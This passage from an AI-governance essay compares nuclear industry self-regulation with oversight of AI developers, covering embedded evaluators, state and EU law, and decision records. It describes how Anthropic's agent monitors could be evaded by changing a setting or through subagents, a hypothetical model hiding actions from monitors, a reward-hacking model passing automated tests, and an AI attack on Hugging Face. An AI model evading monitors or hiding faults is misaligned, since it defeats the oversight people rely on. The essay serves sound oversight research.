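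The utility receives the team's report and a rating from 1 (best) to 5, both confidential. INPO's leaders reveal the ratings at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives. Rees found that this embarrassed the executives with the lowest ratings into acting, because their peers were the only people whose opinion of their plants they couldn't dismiss as ignorant. Confidentiality makes staff more willing to talk to inspectors, but it also keeps people who live near a plant from learning how it did.

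The utilities also face financial pressure to earn good ratings, even if a poor one wouldn't embarrass their chief executives. They insure their plants against damage through a jointly owned company that requires INPO membership and considers their ratings when it sets premiums.

Shame and insurance premiums weren't always enough. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, and its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, learned that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to shut down. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing letter about its management, and the chief executive soon left. Rees calls the regulator the gorilla in the closet. INPO rarely has to mention the commission, but every utility knows that a plant that ignores its peers may have to deal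 with it.

Safety improved a lot. Emergency automatic shutdowns, which are a sign of trouble in a plant, fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in the early 1990s. INPO was not solely responsible, because the commission also tightened its rules after the accident and utilities upgraded their equipment. Unlike the chemical industry, nuclear power had no group of non-members to compare with members.

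The system has also missed serious faults. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant whose warning had gone unheeded in the 1970s, found that acid had eaten a hole almost through the steel lid of the reactor. The hole had been growing for years, and neither INPO's inspectors nor the commission's had found it.

The biggest difference between nuclear power and AI is commercial competition. In the 1980s each American utility generally had a monopoly in its own area, so it lost nothing by teaching another utility how to run a reactor. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and researchers, and an inspector from one who spent two weeks inside the other would learn things worth billions. The leading AI developers share some information on threats and safety through the Frontier Model Forum, an association founded in 2023, but it isn't known to inspect or rate its members. Independent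 embedded evaluators could avoid the risk of rivals spying on each other, but they would lack the practical knowledge of someone who runs a competing system.

### What made the difference

All four efforts started voluntarily, so a voluntary start did not rule out success. Specific demands were not enough to secure it, since Szilard's was as specific as anything at Asilomar. The two stronger cases had other things in common.

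| Condition | Atomic scientists | Recombinant DNA | Responsible Care, to 1996 | INPO | AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The people asking for restraint control the work | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Company leaders do, most staff don't |
| Someone other than the people doing the work checks it | No | Yes, from 1976 | Not required | Yes | Sometimes, by invitation |
| Breaking the rules is costly | No rules to break | Loss of grants | Hardly | Premiums, standing, sometimes jobs | Rarely so far |
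| A government is ready to step in | It was the party they opposed | Yes | Yes, but not to enforce the codes | Yes | In Europe and some states, much less in Washington |
| Members can help each other without losing business | Not relevant | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Only on some safety matters |

Four cases can't show which of these conditions matters most, especially since the conditions tend to occur together. The chemical industry offers the best clue. Its members controlled their own plants and faced real pollution laws, but nobody had to verify that they followed the codes, and little happened if they didn't. Checking and consequences therefore seem to matter a good deal. Peach Bottom suggests that when a company is stubborn, a government has to back the consequences.

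AI developers clearly meet only the first condition, and only at the top. Outside checking has begun, and the best example is METR's and Redwood's work at OpenAI, but OpenAI still chooses what they see. Penalties vary widely. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, which is about ten minutes of revenue for OpenAI at $50 billion a year. Since August the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide revenue, or about $1.5 billion for OpenAI. That might be a large enough threat to change how developers behave, but the Commission has not yet fined an AI company under this power.

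Each AI developer is already vulnerable to the others' failures to some extent. Anthropic searched its own records within days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, much as a utility might have checked its valves after the Three Mile Island accident. But within a year or so of that accident, the utilities had also opened their plants to one another's engineers.

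## How self-scrutiny can feed outside oversight

In October 2026, six people from METR began working in Anthropic's offices with company computers and access to its internal tools. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't turn its supervisors away and a nuclear utility needs INPO's approval to keep its insurance premiums low. An arrangement like this might show governments how to inspect an AI company, but it might also convince them that they don't need to.

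### Knowledge for regulators or a reason to wait

Karnofsky (2024) argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that rules governments write before anyone understands the risks may be bad, but that research thorough enough to settle the matter could take decades. Karnofsky, who is married to Anthropic's president and later joined the company, sees AI companies' safety frameworks as a partial way out of this dilemma. He compares them to the first version of a software product, which is released rough and improved as problems come up. He would rather critics ask how often a company revises its framework, and whether it answers the questions it left open, than complain that the first version lacks rigour.

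This has partly happened, as California, New York and the EU based laws on frameworks that companies had already tried. But the approach needs a date or an event at which a government turns the lessons into law. Otherwise, the learning can go on indefinitely without leading to one.

In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) feared that companies would use self-regulation to prevent stronger rules. In 2019, as campaigners demanded bans on police use of facial recognition, several technology companies stopped resisting regulation and said they supported it. Washington State later passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits and consultation, although many campaigners had wanted a ban. Brennan and her colleagues expected AI companies to do something similar by supporting a federal law that required a little disclosure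 and stopped states from requiring more.

Both accounts can be right about different laws. A weak law can be a useful start if it leaves room for a stronger one. Anthropic's position on this has changed. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Anthropic accepted that Congress could override state laws on the safety matters a federal law covered. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that this was on condition that the federal rules be at least as strict. By November, Amodei wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas. This is close to what Brennan and her colleagues wanted from him, though Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act shows that their fear was reasonable.

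A government also has to be able to use what it learns. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines what would make OpenAI's published proposal for federal rules work. It describes the proposal as "a sequence with unstated prerequisites" that looks like a list of duties. For instance, nobody can compare reports from different companies until someone decides what the reports should measure.

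### Rules that companies write and governments enforce

Ian Ayres, an American lawyer and economist, and John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, proposed a way to combine a company's knowledge with a government's power in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They called it enforced self-regulation. It works roughly like this:

1. The law orders each firm to write safety rules for its own operations. If a firm refuses, the government writes harsher ones for it.
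2. A public agency approves the rules or sends them back as too weak. Citizens' groups can comment first.
3. The firm employs its own inspectors to check that staff follow the rules.
4. If managers overrule the inspectors, the head of inspection must tell the agency, and breaks the law by keeping quiet.
5. The agency checks the inspectors' work and can prosecute a firm that breaks the rules it wrote.

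The firm knows its own operations, so the rules it writes can fit better than general ones and change faster. It can also hardly call its own rules unreasonable. The agency can usually start with persuasion, because the firm knows it may otherwise be fined and eventually lose its licence.

California's SB 53 contains about half of this scheme. The state can fine a large developer that breaks its own published framework, but no agency approves the framework first. A developer can therefore comply with the law by following a weak framework, and it can weaken its framework later as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Under Ayres and Braithwaite's scheme, Anthropic would have needed an agency's consent to drop its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026. Someone at the company would also have had to tell the agency whenever managers overruled the company's safety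 staff.

Ayres and Braithwaite acknowledged that, under their proposal, firms may write rules that are easy to satisfy, inspectors depend on the firm for their pay, and an agency that bargains with each firm separately may be captured. Approval also takes time, and a slow agency would discourage the frequent revisions that Karnofsky wants. The agency could perhaps let developers tighten their rules at once and require approval only to loosen them. It would still need to know enough to recognise a weak rule, and evaluators who work inside the company could help with that.

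### How embedded evaluators work

Most outside testers send a model questions over the internet and study its answers. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues that this method misses many dangers that arise inside the company, where models write code, run experiments and monitor other models. An embedded evaluator usually works in the developer's offices, with about the same access as the company's own risk assessors.

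METR first tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors Anthropic's AI agents. The monitors covered only activity labeled as Claude Code, the company's coding tool, so changing one setting could hide an agent's work from them. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. It also found a bug that kept the monitors from covering subagents, to which an agent delegates parts of its task. A remote tester would probably have missed both flaws.

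Evaluators need to examine systems, read internal documents and question staff so they can check one source against another. An incident log may not match a manager's account, and an engineer may know that nobody follows a written procedure. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face attack, they couldn't query the model involved. They also planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, and the AI agents that helped them read the records cost about $400,000 to run.

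Charnock and colleagues recommend keeping evaluators in place continuously, because developers change their systems too quickly for evaluators to learn much from occasional visits. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators may also choose times when it expects good results. But staff could behave differently if evaluators are always present, for example by moving awkward conversations to channels the evaluators can't read.

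The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI, has set minimum conditions for such testing. Charnock and colleagues report that, under these conditions, evaluators should disclose and manage conflicts of interest and avoid significant commercial ties to the developer. No payment or other reward should depend on what they find. These conditions might permit a small fixed fee, but they are unlikely to permit a contract that provides a large part of an evaluator's income.

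METR has accepted free computing credits from developers for its research, according to *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. But in August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which should be enough for it to survive without a developer's fees.

An evaluator still needs the developer to keep giving it access, and its staff may hope to work for the developer one day, as Karpf warned. American law makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work at a bank they supervised. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI evaluators and say organisations could rotate their staff, but both measures would be hard to follow because few people have the necessary skills.

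**Freedom to publish.** The Forum's conditions give evaluators full editorial control. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove narrow kinds of sensitive information, but not findings that are only embarrassing, and the evaluators would say whether the removals affected their conclusions. OpenAI's agreement with METR and Redwood gave the developer more control, letting it remove any non-public information except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. OpenAI seems to have used this power sparingly, but another company might not.

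Some developers may want a clause that lets them withdraw before evaluators publish anything. More companies might then take part, but the published evaluations would mostly cover those with little to hide.

If evaluators think a monitor is failing and the developer disagrees, somebody has to decide what happens next. METR's public report on its March pilot describes no procedure for this, though Anthropic acted quickly on some of the serious findings. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators go first to a senior employee responsible for safety, then to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. In time, they would also like evaluators to take especially serious or unresolved concerns to a government agency. The evaluators could not stop anything themselves at any of these stages.

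Developers reasonably worry that outside evaluators could expose their secrets. METR reported that attackers had stolen one of its access keys earlier in 2026, although the key worked only for public models. This risk favours embedding evaluators with the developer over testing remotely, because evaluators who work on the developer's own computers don't have to take sensitive information elsewhere.

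### What Anthropic and OpenAI had begun

Outlook India reports that in September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators check whether Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training. Agreeing on terms took a month. In CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Reuters says that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and announced METR's access on 15 October.

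METR can publish its assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that the two agreed on beforehand. METR can then say publicly that a removal was unjustified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026).

The evaluators can't access customer data, confidential legal advice or the architecture of the models. Anthropic worries about sharing the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

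METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic has created two lower levels of access. At the lowest, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of the company's August risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators at the middle level get more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic was also holding early talks with Hugging Face.

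METR's terms are good on freedom to publish but weaker on who picks the evaluator. According to The Decoder, Anthropic had proposed a system in June for rating evaluators and assigning them to developers, so that no company could choose a lenient one. In October, Anthropic picked its own evaluator. METR is a demanding choice, since it had already said that Anthropic might have crossed its threshold for automated research sooner than the company thought. But another developer could follow the same procedure and choose a more lenient evaluator.

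The team is also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the paperwork. Team size alone doesn't determine whether oversight can work, since the American nuclear regulator stations as few as two resident inspectors at a plant. But a reactor changes much more slowly than a frontier model, and its inspectors can rely on decades of written standards.

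Altman promised in September that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access. Charnock and colleagues describe only one example of embedded work at OpenAI, the investigation by METR and Redwood. Because that investigation came before the promise and covered a single incident, it isn't evidence that OpenAI has kept the promise.

### The test in "Who Can Say No?"

To test promises like these, Rosenbacke and colleagues want every developer to say publicly who inside the company can veto a decision and who is accountable for approving it. They also ask who outside the company checks the decision, what that person can do if they disagree, and what will happen when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They judge the answers by four criteria, which OpenAI's 30-minute rule only partly met: a named decision owner, a date, a number and a stop.

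They want the owner to be an individual, not a committee or a job title, so that other people can later ask that person why he or she made the decision. They also want a company to admit it if nobody has used its stop or tested it in front of independent observers. But they don't want companies to compete over how often they stop, because a company that listens to objections early may rarely need to. They think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative.

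METR's access to Anthropic has a specified date and number of evaluators. But METR can't stop anything, and the accounts by CNA and Infobae don't name anyone who has to act on its findings. Anthropic's delayed training run is a stronger example, because Amodei announced the delay under his own name and the company actually used its power to stop.

To make such answers possible, Rosenbacke and colleagues want companies to write a record before each important decision. These decisions include releases and earlier choices, such as which incidents to class as minor. The company would record who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and how, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. Staff would later add what happened. An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that names whoever owns the decision but not those who objected,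 so that junior researchers can object more safely.

If something goes badly wrong, the people conducting a public review judge whether the decision was reasonable given what the person responsible for it knew. Judging only the result would encourage managers to behave like a surgeon who keeps his death rate down by turning away the sickest patients.

Company lawyers will probably dislike keeping a list of warnings that executives overrode. A federal court once made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and such a list would be even more useful to someone suing an AI company. A developer that keeps these records voluntarily takes this risk while its competitors avoid it. Rosenbacke and colleagues think a developer loses little by going first, because publishing who decides doesn't reveal how a model works or slow its development, but they may be underestimating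 the lawyers' objections. A law requiring every large developer to keep these records would remove the disadvantage.

### What outsiders can enforce

The table compares three laws with the voluntary accord that several AI companies signed at the White House.

| Arrangement | What the company does | Who checks | Who outside the company can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publishes a safety framework and follows it; reports critical safety incidents; sends summaries of the risks from using its models internally | State officials, who can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation | Nobody under this law |
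| Illinois's SB 315 | Publishes a framework and hires a third party each year to audit whether it complies with the law | The auditor | Not the auditor |
| EU AI Act | Assesses and reduces systemic risks; reports serious incidents | The AI Office, which can demand documents and test models | The European Commission, within the EU |
| White House accord | Sets up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The outside auditor or evaluator | Nobody |

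Under SB 53, a developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must also submit summaries of internal risks every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule. But the law defines incidents narrowly, and most kinds require death or injury. Another kind covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe, but excludes tests designed to bring out such behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began in a hacking test, so lawyers could argue whether a similar attack would count.

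Unlike California's officials, the Illinois auditor has a reason to look inside the company every year, but a company with a weak framework can still pass the audit.

If the European Commission has serious concerns about a systemic risk, it can do more than fine a developer. It can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it from the European market. The EU's code of practice also requires signatories, with some exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. The Commission's powers mainly concern models on sale in Europe, so it has much less control over a model that an American company uses only for its own research.

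Trump and executives of six technology companies signed the accord on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the outside auditor and the internal team both report to an independent board committee, which must make sure the company fixes any faults. The companies also agreed to monitor their models' alignment during training and to keep them from hacking into other systems. They will meet regularly to set standards, but the government does not appoint auditors or prescribe testing methods. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves", and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary.

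The accord gives some support to the view that self-scrutiny postpones law, because the administration got commitments to audits without asking Congress to require any. However, Amodei still asked for legislation two months later, and he cited the accord as support for embedded evaluators. Legislators can also now ask the signatories why they would object to a law requiring what they have already agreed to do.

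### Amodei's principles for legislation

In June, Amodei had asked for mandatory tests for risks such as hacking, biological weapons and loss of control, and wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. His five principles in November went further. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) sets them out:

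1. **Risk assessment.** A developer assesses the risks before it starts training a new frontier model and before it uses the model internally, as well as before release. It makes serious incidents public.
2. **Testing and auditing.** A government body, or a third party that the government approves, tests and audits the developer. If the risk to society is unacceptable, the authorities can block training, internal use or release.
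3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get access close to an employee's.
4. **A speed limit.** A developer waits about 60 to 90 days before it uses a much more capable model to improve the next one. The regulator can extend the wait.
5. **Pacing.** Models above a given level of capability have to meet matching standards of safety and security. If they don't, the authorities can halt training or deployment.

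The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. They would not replace liability, so a company that obeyed them could still have to pay for harm caused by its carelessness. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with Amodei about this and about leaving states free to pass stricter laws.

The most important change since June is that the government could act before a release. A law that covered only releases would have done little about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible. This power is also the hardest to use well, because a regulator can test a finished model but has to forecast what a training run will produce.

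Amodei describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards following these principles. Besides delaying its training run, the company has moved dozens of technical staff from building models to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others. It has begun requiring staff to do its most sensitive training and run its most sensitive models on computers with tightly restricted access. It is also reviewing the environments and data it uses for training.

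These steps fall well short of the principles in two ways. Anthropic's own wait before using a new model for further research is a 14-day trial, less than a quarter of the minimum it wants the law to impose. Nobody outside the company can stop a training run, though Anthropic could change that without a new law. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that after a company publishes who makes its decisions, it should sign a contract giving an outsider the power to stop those decisions.

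Anthropic also kept releasing new models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to *Страх от загуба на контрол*. This is consistent with Amodei's view that pacing doesn't mean stopping, but it makes the question of who can block a release more urgent.

### One objection, followed to the regulator

Suppose a large Californian developer hosts evaluators on the terms Anthropic gave METR, keeps the decision records that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, and sells its models in Europe. Two weeks before a release, one of its researchers finds that the new model hid its actions from a monitor in 4 of 500 test runs, and she thinks the release should wait.

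She enters her objection in the decision record. The executive who owns the decision could delay the release that afternoon. He decides that a rate of 0.8% is tolerable because a second monitor will also cover customers' use, and he records this under his own name. He has to give a reason that others can check, which he might have avoided in a meeting.

The embedded evaluators can read the record and the test results, and she can speak to them as she would to a colleague. They repeat her test. If the model really hides its actions in 0.8% of runs, the chance of seeing at least one case is about 98% in 500 new runs but only about 55% in 100, so they need the developer to give them enough computing power and time for the larger test. They find three more cases, and when they try the second monitor, it misses two of them.

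The evaluators take this to the executive, who still disagrees, and then to the board, which can order a delay. The evaluators can't order one themselves, but they can warn the board that they will publish their disagreement. The board therefore has to consider how the release will look if something goes wrong later. However, the evaluators may publish too late if their next quarterly report is due a month after the release.

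State officials probably won't hear about this in time. An objection does not count as a critical safety incident, and the next summary of internal risks may not be due for weeks. If the release breaks the developer's own framework, California's attorney general can seek a fine afterwards. An auditor in Illinois may find the record at the next annual audit but could still conclude that the company followed its procedures.

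The European AI Office could ask for the test results and examine the model, and the Commission could eventually restrict its sale in the EU. But someone would have to alert the office first, and the investigation would probably take more than two weeks.

| Who | What they can see before the release | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher | Her own results and, if the company allows it, the executive's reply | No |
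| The executive | Everything | Yes |
| The evaluators | The record, the tests and the staff | No, but they can publish their disagreement |
| The board | What the executive and the evaluators bring to it | Yes |
| Officials in California and the auditor in Illinois | Probably nothing about this dispute | No |
| The EU's AI Office and the Commission | Nothing unless the company or somebody else alerts them | In the EU, but probably not in time |
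| The public | A summary of the decision, if the company publishes one | No |

The evaluators know about the problem in time but can't stop the release. The Commission has the power to stop it but probably won't find out soon enough, so a duty to alert the regulator would help. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted a firm's chief inspector to report whenever managers overruled the inspectors, and an embedded evaluator could have the same duty. Amodei's second principle would give an American agency the power to act on the alert.

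A duty to alert the government would also make developers more nervous about hosting evaluators, and some would refuse if they could. It therefore works best alongside a duty to host them.

### When fewer people can judge the work

The researcher in this example noticed the problem because she looked at the test runs herself. Fewer people now do this. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers are giving AI agents more of the research, then the job of checking it, and eventually perhaps the decisions.

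Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work every week, or one or two in every thousand. Other AI systems filter and summarise the flags, and people then read about 50 of the transcripts. If each took half an hour to read, the company would need 1,250 people working full-time to read every flagged transcript. Many flags may be false alarms, so reading them all could be a poor use of those people's time. But if the filtering removes the wrong transcripts, nobody will see the problems they would have objected to.

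Automated checks can miss serious faults. Anthropic trained a model called Hacker-Opus to pursue rewards in undesirable ways. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's automated alignment tests found no severe problem, although the model was strongly inclined to join a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Outsiders have the same difficulty, as when METR and Redwood left much of their reading at OpenAI to AI agents that were often unreliable.

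Errors could then build up from one model to the next. Pistillo and colleagues warn that a misaligned model could pass its faults to a successor it helps train, or could hide those faults in a successor it helps test.

Competition makes it harder for companies to keep people involved, because waiting for them slows the work. Anthropic reports that sessions with Claude spend around 80% of their time waiting for a person. A company that removed all the waiting could in principle finish the same sessions five times as fast. People still make the major decisions about training and release, but a manager may approve work after reading only an AI's summary of it. Rosenbacke and colleagues want a named person to be responsible even for the standing instructions that agents carry out, but this provides much less accountability if that person can't follow what the agents did.

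Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report, by a common standard, how much checking and decision-making they have left to AI. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, would write the standard. Each company now chooses its own measures, so a regulator can't easily tell which has left the most to AI. The reports wouldn't make anyone better at judging the work, but they could show an evaluator which work no person was checking.

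Rosenbacke and colleagues also want developers to publish how long they take to build a model and how long they take to check it. Suppose both once took 60 days, and AI then cuts building to 30 days while checking still takes 60. If the company uses each new model straight away, it can finish a successor before it knows whether the first model was safe to use. A compulsory 60-day wait would give the checkers time to finish first, but a 14-day wait would not.
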